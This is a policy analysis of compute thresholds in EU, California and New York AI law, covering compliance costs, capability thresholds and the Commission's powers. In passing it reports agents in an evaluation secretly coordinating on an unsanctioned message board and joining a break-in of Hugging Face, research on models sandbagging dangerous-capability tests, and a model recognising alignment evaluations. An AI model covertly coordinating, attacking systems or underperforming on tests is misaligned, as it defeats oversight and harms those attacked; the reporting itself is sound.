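The terms of supply can determine who is responsible for a model. Suppose a small Canadian company gets a model outside the EU, builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. If the supplier has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, the European Commission treats the Canadian company as the model's provider. Otherwise, the supplier remains responsible. If the model has systemic risk, a company treated as its provider would have to evaluate and secure it, possibly without access to the parameters or the training data.

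A company can also become a provider by paying a contractor to develop a model and then marketing it under its own name. It is less clear whether customers become providers when they fine-tune a model through a supplier's online service. The Commission says that control over the parameters may help decide who made the modification, so the customer is less likely to be considered responsible for it if the supplier keeps the parameters.

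Under New York's original act, a buyer could also have become covered by contract. If it acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model from the developer, it would have replaced the seller as the large developer. The amended act has no such clause.

### What California asks of small and large developers

The California Legislature divided the duties in SB 53 between all frontier developers and those above the $500 million revenue line like this:

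| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Basic facts about the model, its intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
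| Safety framework | Not required | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | Not required | Send the state summaries of assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging; tell safety staff their rights | Also provide an anonymous reporting channel |
| State civil penalties | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

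A small frontier developer's release report has only seven items, and a developer that already publishes a model card (a standard description of a model) can include them there. Frontier developers of every size are also barred from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A startup that failed to publish its report would break the law, but the law sets no fine for it. The whistleblower rules have more force, because employees can sue a frontier developer of any size and recover their legal fees if they win.

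A startup with little revenue of its own may still be "large". The $500 million test includes the revenue of any company that controls the startup or is under the same control, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company is in the upper tier. The test also counts revenue from outside AI, so a bank or retailer that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would probably qualify immediately.

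### How New York's amendments changed the scope

The original RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendments removed this minimum cost and the clause on distilled models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced them with California's two tiers.

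Under the original act, a startup with little revenue that had spent $150 million training a frontier model would have had every duty. Under the amended act, it would only have to publish a release report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. As in California, penalties for missing reports apply only to large developers.

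On the other hand, the original act's $100 million minimum cost would have protected startups as computing became cheaper. The act measured cost by the market price of cloud computing for the final training run, and on that basis a 10^26 run costs about $140 million today. If prices keep falling by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year, the cost will drop below $100 million in roughly a year. After that, a company could have trained a 10^26 model and stayed outside the original act, but under the amended act it will be a frontier developer, although with light duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the companies covered by the original threshold as a different and "potentially broader" set, which fits this mixed result.

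New York also exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. The exemption does not mention universities elsewhere, even though the act covers models that operate in New York. California has no academic exemption.

### What compliance would cost

Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate of the cost of SB 53 or of the final EU duties for general-purpose models, and most of the figures people cite measure something else.

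The most detailed cost estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society. The paper priced a draft of the EU rules that was stricter than several alternatives then under negotiation. It assumed five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Its figures add up to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, €980,000 for 10^25 and €1.4 million for 10^26.

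The Future Society called these costs negligible, at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. But that investment, €234 million for a 10^25 model, includes buying the chips and paying a year's wages at half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. A startup would rent the chips for $14 million, and €980,000 in compliance costs is 7 or 8 percent of that. For a 10^24 model, compliance would cost more than half as much as the chips. Counting staff and failed experiments would lower those shares, but much of the compliance cost is the same for a small model as for a large one, so it is a greater burden on a small developer. The Future Society also had an interest in a low figure, since it argued for stricter rules in the same paper.

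*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, which opposes the RAISE Act and was published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, used a very different method. It asked chatbots to read the act and estimate the work involved. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. At the €200,000 salary The Future Society assumed for legal and operations staff, and 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly €110,000 to €280,000. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* justifies the method on the grounds that existing estimates of compliance costs are "notoriously unreliable" and chatbots might produce more realistic ones. But no company has yet had to comply with the RAISE Act, so the chatbots' answers can't be checked against actual costs.

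Some cost estimates for the EU Act as a whole are higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the Act, cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models, and up to 17 percent on top of development costs. Both figures are second-hand, and neither is specific to general-purpose models.

These estimates suggest that the EU's systemic-risk duties could cost a startup around a million euros per model, though the true cost could be much higher or lower. California's duties for small frontier developers should cost far less, because they don't include the safety framework or the risk assessments.

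### How exposed each group is under present law

Startups that train their own language models are the most exposed, almost entirely because of European law. Many will already be above 10^23 FLOP and so have to write documentation. The expensive duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, or possibly after a large modification costing a few million dollars. In the United States, a startup has no duties under these laws until it trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and few startups could raise the $140 million needed for the chips.

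Academics would have to do little for now. An academic lab that releases a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in Europe may need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and considerably more paperwork if it chooses a restrictive licence. California has no academic exemption, but this will matter only if a university can pay for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

Deployers, who use or build on other people's models, are the least exposed, and cheaper computing barely affects them. None of the three state laws treats a company as a frontier developer for using a model. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) still advises companies that develop or deploy frontier models to check whether the law covers them, and keep checking because the definitions will probably expand. In Europe, deployers mainly need to check their supplier's terms and be careful about selling a modified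 model under their own name. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that companies that make only small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

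## Do compute thresholds track capability, and would capability thresholds do better?

The compute thresholds behind these duties are a proxy for what a model can do, and the proxy gets less accurate over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold still covers models that have become ordinary and misses capable models that were trained efficiently.

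GPT-4 illustrates both errors. OpenAI launched it in March 2023, and its training used about twice the compute of the EU threshold. Dean Ball, a policy analyst now at OpenAI, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from autumn 2024, that models with 8 billion parameters already matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks. If such a model learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training took

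6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

which is nearly thirty times less than GPT-4. A company that repeated GPT-4's training run today would get a mediocre model, and the EU would still presume that it has systemic risk. The 8-billion-parameter model would only be in the lower tier.

### How fast the required compute falls

The usual figure for algorithmic efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and separated the improvement that came from larger models and more text from the improvement that came with the passing years. The compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months:

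compute needed after t months = compute needed now × (1/2)^(t/8)

At that rate, the compute required falls tenfold in about 27 months. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, would take 10^25 by the end of 2027. Given the range, that date could fall anywhere from the beginning of 2027 to the summer of 2029.

Over eighteen months, this rate gives a factor of only five, compared with thirty in the GPT-4 example. Part of the difference probably comes from training small models on text that larger ones generated. The factor of thirty is probably also overstated, because a small model can match GPT-4 on a popular benchmark without matching its breadth.

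Small developers may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models and measured how much compute each one had saved. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, compared with an estimated total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so a company training at 10^23 FLOP can't assume that its compute requirements will halve every eight months just because the frontier's do.

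### Capable models below the thresholds

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the study that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. Three of them have published sizes and amounts of training text, which allow a rough calculation:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
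|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba QwQ-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

All three are below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. The figures leave out later training, which probably adds too little to change that. Of the other five, only Grok-3 had an estimate above 10^26 on Epoch AI's 2025 list.

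R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models. Their developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to make them write out long workings before they reply. Much of the extra computation happens when somebody asks a question, and the laws count only training. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 50,000-token answer from R1 costs

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^4) = 3.7 × 10^15 operations

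A 500-token answer takes a hundredth of that computation. A user can therefore use a hundred times as much computation on a hard problem without moving the model closer to a legal threshold. Ball thought SB 1047, which was supposed to regulate the next generation of frontier models, would probably not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

Other improvements add almost nothing to the legal total either. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting and access to tools. Most improved a model's score on the relevant benchmark as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The one-off compute needed was usually less than 1 percent of that used in the original training. Distillation has a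 similar effect, because the compute that trained the stronger model doesn't count toward the new model's total.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, the evidence that frontier models could fall below the American threshold came mostly from outsiders' estimates. Then Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. McCandlish expects that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, abilities could improve faster even if training runs don't grow much, IT之家 reported.

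If McCandlish is right, SB 53 required no release report for most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, which it probably has.

The statement is hard to use for anything more precise because McCandlish gave no figure for any single model and didn't explain how Anthropic adds up its operations. For instance, it isn't clear whether the smaller Claude models learned from a larger one. If they did, their low totals would be weak evidence of what a company without such a model could achieve. In the LessWrong thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the threshold and that Mythos and Fable were above it.

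The disclosure also supports a policy that Anthropic has argued for since June 2026, a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. But McCandlish said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and that publishing the information has a competitive downside.

The thread's author, backslashN, drew a gloomier conclusion, that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. That goes further than the statement supports, because a run of 5 × 10^25 operations is below the American threshold but still costs about $70 million in chip rental. The disclosure shows that the largest companies can stay under the threshold, but it doesn't show that small ones can reach the frontier.

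### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. SB 53 had been in force for half a year, but California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

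McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, saying that reliance on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside the rules. The state's explanation, as Pho reports it, points to the definition of a reportable incident. The California Legislature limited "critical safety incidents" in SB 53 to four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
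2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the break-in. The California State Assembly's summary defines a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That leaves the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. A lawyer could argue that a secret message board amounts to such deception, but would also have to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were in an evaluation.

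McCandlish could also be right, because all four kinds of incident concern frontier models. If the model behind the agents used less than 10^26 FLOP, that is a second reason the law did not cover the incident. But a lower compute threshold would not have fixed the problem by itself, because the incident still would not have met any of the four definitions.

SB 1047's compute threshold also started at 10^26 operations. Its reporting duty covered cases where a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm by doing so. That wording fits the break-in better. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

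Proposals since then have mostly treated incident reporting as a separate problem from the compute threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

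### Ball's dilemma

Ball's essay describes a dilemma in updating compute thresholds. If legislators leave a threshold unchanged, it will cover more and more of the industry, including startups, as computing gets cheaper. If they raise it to protect startups, efficient developers will soon build models below the new threshold that are as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

In the United States in 2026, missing capable models is a bigger problem for compute thresholds than covering small companies. Cheaper chips take seven to nine years to cut the cost of a 10^26 run tenfold, so few startups will reach the American threshold this decade. But raising the threshold to 10^27 today would exempt every model whose total training compute is known, because the largest published estimate, the New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, is just under that. In the EU, where the threshold is ten times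 lower, the two problems are closer in size.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from autumn 2024, replies that critics expect too much of compute thresholds. It defends them only as a first filter for testing, as Heim and Koessler did. It adds that other thresholds, such as the number of users, are even worse guides to performance, and that many can be measured only after release, when it may be too late.

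This reply deals with the first half of the dilemma better than the second. A filter can catch too many models without much harm if the test that follows is cheap, but it has to catch the dangerous ones. Transformer relied on the best language models having consistently been those trained with the most compute. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP are exceptions, especially compared with xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26. A filter at 10^25 would presumably miss fewer such models, but more companies would have to be tested. Transformer deliberately left open whether the threshold should rise or fall over the long term.

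Ball also objected that developers might spread a training run over many data centres so that it goes unnoticed at each one. This would be a serious problem for rules that make cloud companies report large customers, but it matters less for the laws discussed here, which count a model's total operations wherever they happen. Transformer also doubted that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

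### Drawing the line by capability

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a law should be based on a system's actual risks instead of its cost and compute. One proposed California ballot measure would partly do this. It would create a state commission to set a capability threshold and regulate companies whose systems exceed it (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The measure would cover only companies that also do substantial AI research and development in the state and meet a size threshold, based for example on valuation, capital raised or spending.

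The size test matters, because a fixed level of capability becomes common much sooner than a fixed amount of compute becomes cheap. The price of computation falls about 1.4-fold a year. The compute needed for a given ability falls about 2.8-fold a year if it halves every eight months. Multiplied together, these make the cost of a given ability fall about fourfold a year:

| Threshold that costs $140 million to reach today | Yearly fall in cost | Time until it costs $14 million |
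|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 1.4-fold | 7 years |
| The ability that 10^26 operations buy today | 4-fold | 20 months |

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, spread capabilities faster still. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. In "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026), Epoch AI found a somewhat longer gap for hacking. These gaps would be longer if measured against the stronger models that companies haven't released.

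By next summer, an open-weight model could therefore exceed a capability threshold set just above today's best public model. Anyone who can afford the chips to run that model would then have the capability too. The ballot measure would apply to companies that "develop or maintain operational control over" such systems, so without the size test it could cover a startup that had only downloaded one. The EU's underlying capability test avoids this by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

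Measuring capability is harder than counting operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, when the department recommends new definitions, it must consider whether developers can learn early if the law covers them, whether the check is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute thresholds do well on early notice and simplicity. They are harder to verify than their supporters hoped, since outsiders had greatly overestimated Anthropic's totals.

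A capability threshold fails the first of these almost by definition, because a developer would have to train the model and then pay for tests to find out whether it was in scope. Transformer's essay warns that evaluating every new model this way would be a "death knell" for many startups. On Epoch's 2025 counts, even testing only the models above 10^23 FLOP would take about ten times as many evaluations as testing those above 10^25, most of them on models with no realistic chance of being dangerous.

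The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, so a tester who gives the model no tools may rate it below a threshold that it will pass within weeks in users' hands. A regulator could specify the tools and the amount of computation for each answer, but would have to keep revising the specification as techniques improved. A developer who wants to stay outside the law's scope also has an incentive to test less thoroughly.

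A model may also score below its ability on a test. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores on harmless ones, and both models did so. A model that recognises a test might in principle do this unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This doesn't show that the model underperformed, and alignment evaluations test how a model behaves, not the limits of its ability. Still, a regulator who relied on low scores would need some way to rule out deliberate underperformance.

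A cheaper measure would avoid some of these problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, the average error a model makes in predicting text before any reinforcement learning:

loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers already track the loss during training, and it doesn't depend on a tester's skill with prompts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use it, along with other measurements, to set limits on their own progress.

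Pretraining loss would leave a large gap as a legal threshold because it doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for instance, have the same pretraining loss, although R1 is far better at mathematics. Comparing different companies' models would also require testing them on the same text and adjusting for the different ways they divide it into tokens. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

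### Who reaches a capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why small developers need not catch up with large ones, even if the cost of a given ability falls fourfold every year. Greater efficiency has an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets a better model for the same money. Large investors benefit from the performance effect too, so they tend to discover new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

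Suppose a leading company spends $140 million on the chips for a training run and triples that every year, while a small company spends $1.4 million every year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms. "Effective compute" below means the number of operations needed to produce the same ability with year-0 methods.

| Year | Leader's actual FLOP | Leader's effective compute | Small company's actual FLOP | Small company's effective compute |
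|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^30 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

By year 4, the small company has a better model than the leader had at the start, but is much further behind the leader than before. A capability threshold fixed at the leader's original level would cover the small company during the fourth year, while a compute threshold of 10^26 wouldn't cover it until about year 14.

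Which threshold works better depends on the danger. A compute threshold does reasonably well for capabilities that nobody has seen before, because the leading developer is likely to reach them first and is far above the threshold. For this reason, Pilz, Heim and Brown wanted large investors to test their models and share information. But if a capability stays dangerous after it has become common, such as help with making a biological weapon, a compute threshold misses the small company that has it. A capability threshold would cover every developer at that level, but a regulator would then have hundreds of them to supervise. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommended that governments use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences, and that they intervene directly in the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

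They may not have long. In the example, the small company takes more than three years to reach the leader's starting point, but the best open-weight models currently catch up in three to seven months. Their developers have far more than $1.4 million to spend, and they can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

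## Can the European Commission change the threshold without a new law?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold on its own initiative. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change but not amend it. The Commission can also place a single model in the top tier regardless of its training compute. It has had the power to change the threshold since 1 August 2024, but its consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

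How far the Commission can go alone depends on what it wants to change:

| Change | What it takes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower 10^25, or add a benchmark | Delegated act | Parliament or the Council, within three to six months |
| Update the criteria for designating individual models | Delegated act | Parliament or the Council, within three to six months |
| Place one model in the top tier | Commission decision | The provider, by asking for a reassessment after six months or going to court |
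| Move the 10^23 indicator for the lower tier | New guidelines | Nobody in advance, though the Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means |
| Redefine which capabilities count | New law | Parliament or the Council, by voting it down |

### How the number would change

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under a power the legislature has written into a law. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Better algorithms and more efficient hardware are the article's two examples of developments that could make a change necessary.

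Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, and the European Commission's own wording has moved the same way. The Commission wrote in an early Q&A that it "may update the threshold", and in its more recent *General FAQ* that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". But the Act sets no deadline for this duty and no test for when a change becomes necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that where a law does not specify timing, the Commission decides when to act. A startup that thought the threshold was out of date would struggle to show that the Commission had failed in its duty.

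The procedure is in Article 97, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, partly rewrote in July 2026:

1. The Commission adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
2. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
3. If either objects, the act fails. If neither does, it enters into force, and it can do so early if both say they won't object.

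If the Commission notified an act in early December 2026, the act would normally take effect in March 2027, or in June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. Either can object to the act, but neither can rewrite it. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an objection needs a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so no two governments, even France and Germany, could block a change by themselves.

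Parliament or the Council can also take the power away at any time, although acts already in force would stay valid. Otherwise the power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless one of them objects at least three months before the term ends. The Commission has to report on its use of the power about nine months before the end of the term, around the end of October 2028.

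### The definition behind the number

Article 290 also limits delegated acts to changing the "non-essential" elements of a law, because the essential ones are reserved for the legislature. The number 10^25 is probably non-essential, since Parliament and the Council listed it as something the Commission may amend. The definition behind it is much harder to change by delegated act.

That definition, in Article 3(64), requires high-impact capabilities to be at least equal to those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. This threshold is relative, so a model that was among the best in 2024 can drop out of the definition by 2026 without changing. The European Commission likewise wrote in its Q&A that the set of models with systemic risk may change over time with the state of the art and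 as society adapts to more capable models.

Article 51(3) does not let the Commission amend Article 3, so only a new law can change the definition there. For example, the Commission could not extend the top tier to every model that can write working software.

The Commission may amend the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" of Article 51, but paragraph 1 doesn't contain a number. It lists the two conditions for entering the top tier, which are high-impact capabilities and designation. A lawyer might argue that the Commission can therefore change the conditions themselves. A more cautious reading, which fits Article 290 better, is that the Commission can specify how to measure high-impact capabilities, for example by naming a benchmark and a score.

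Adding a new threshold could widen the rules without changing the existing one of 10^25. The European Commission mentioned the possibility of "additional thresholds" alongside a change to the existing one. If it also presumed that models above a certain benchmark score were in scope, an efficiently trained model could be covered because of its test results alone. As with any capability threshold, the score would have to keep rising as the best models improved, or it would cover more than the most capable models.

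### Raising the threshold is easier to justify than lowering it

Article 51(3) lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold, but the definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising it. A delegated act has to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and 10^25 FLOP is now only 1 or 2 percent of the compute used in the largest known training runs. Most models just above 10^25 probably don't match the most advanced models, so a higher threshold would bring the presumption closer to the definition.

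To justify a lower threshold, the Commission would need evidence that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP match the most advanced ones. It could cite algorithmic progress, which Article 51(3) mentions, but better algorithms also improve the leading models, so the level a smaller model has to reach keeps rising. A model just under 10^25 FLOP would have to match a competitor trained with at least fifty times as much compute.

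DeepSeek's R1 was among the notable frontier models of early 2025, although its training used only about a third of the threshold of 10^25 operations. The case for lowering the threshold would be reasonable if several models like R1 appeared every year. If they appeared only occasionally, the Commission could designate them one at a time, and a general reduction would be hard to call necessary.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would also cover much smaller developers, because the chips for a training run of that size cost about $1.4 million, which many startups and some universities could afford. Parliament or the Council could well object to such a change, and a company could challenge it in court by arguing that the new threshold had nothing to do with the most advanced models.

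There is also a limit on how far the Commission can raise the threshold. At 10^26, the presumption would not cover most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A smaller increase would do less damage. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have cut the number of developers covered from twelve to six. Mistral, the only EU company on the list, would have been among the six released, since its largest model was at 2.1 × 10^25.

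### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can regulate a particular model without changing any threshold. Under Article 51(1)(b), it can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. It can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but didn't.

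The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. A passage from the Act's preamble, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, adds the model's autonomy, scalability, the tools it can use and its number of business and end users. The Commission is supposed to weigh all these criteria together.

The number of users matters most for smaller developers because it depends little on how much they spend on training. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A startup with a cheap, popular model could reach that number long before it could afford a 10^25 FLOP training run.

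Passing the reach threshold doesn't trigger any duties by itself. Reach is one criterion among several, and the Commission still has to decide that the model's overall impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. A small general-purpose model that can operate other software on its own, and that thousands of companies have connected to their systems, would be a more plausible choice than a translation model with 20,000 business customers. In its Q&A, the Commission gave reach, scalability and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks) as reasons why a model below the compute threshold might pose systemic risks.

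The Commission can also update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, so the figure of 10,000 business users can change just as the 10^25 threshold can. A change to the user figure would in one respect worry a startup more, because a developer can calculate its compute before training but can't easily predict how many businesses will sign up, or how the Commission will weigh that number against the other criteria.

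A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation after six months. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the request to contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Progress in other companies' models might be such a reason, since a model that matched the best ones in January may be well behind them by July. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

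The Commission does not seem to have used this route yet. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but its page on the article links to the guidelines and not to a list. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission document had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, among other secondary rules. It was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

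The panel that would issue the alerts has also only just started work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the meeting took place on 23 November 2026 and was the members' first in person.

### How a developer can contest the presumption

The Act also has a way out for a company that crosses 10^25 with an unremarkable model. Suppose a startup trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens in 2027:

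6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The chips cost about $17 million at today's prices. When the startup notifies the Commission, it can attach arguments that the model should not be in the top tier, such as test results that show the model far behind the leading ones. The Commission explicitly accepts this type of argument in its FAQ.

If the Commission accepts the startup's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the startup, but if it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a cautious startup would have to start evaluating and securing its model while it waited. Even if it won, it might by then have spent much of the money that the exemption was supposed to save.

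The startup also bears the burden of proof. Its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. That wording works when nearly every model above 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced, but it fits poorly when dozens of models cross the threshold and most are behind the frontier, because models without exceptional abilities are then the norm. The Commission could routinely accept such arguments, but it would still have to review each one.

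A provider whose first arguments the Commission rejected also seems to be worse off than one whose model the Commission designated. Article 52 gives the provider of a designated model a right to a reassessment after six months, but gives the other provider no equivalent right, even if its model has since fallen years behind newer ones.

### The revision that governments asked for

In July 2025, a few days before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission was planning to brief the member states on an update to the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the risks of advanced AI, also supported a revision, but not necessarily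 a higher threshold, so they may have wanted something different from the two governments. The experts also wanted a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already contains one.

The Commission was due to present its plan to the AI Board, where the member states' representatives meet, on 18 September 2025. It could draw on technical advice from a pool of outside experts, which its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), had coordinated since September 2024. The centre published six of their studies in October 2025. One was on training compute thresholds, another proposed a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and a third examined reach as a criterion for systemic risk. These three topics correspond closely to what the Commission can change by delegated act: the compute threshold, the benchmarks and the Annex XIII criteria.

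The Commission did not revise the threshold in the next few months. In February 2026, the LexisNexis summary of the Commission's internal document listed a "compute-threshold review" among the year's priorities. A review can end without a change, and in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, despite requests from governments and experts. By then, the threshold reflected technology from about two and a half years earlier.

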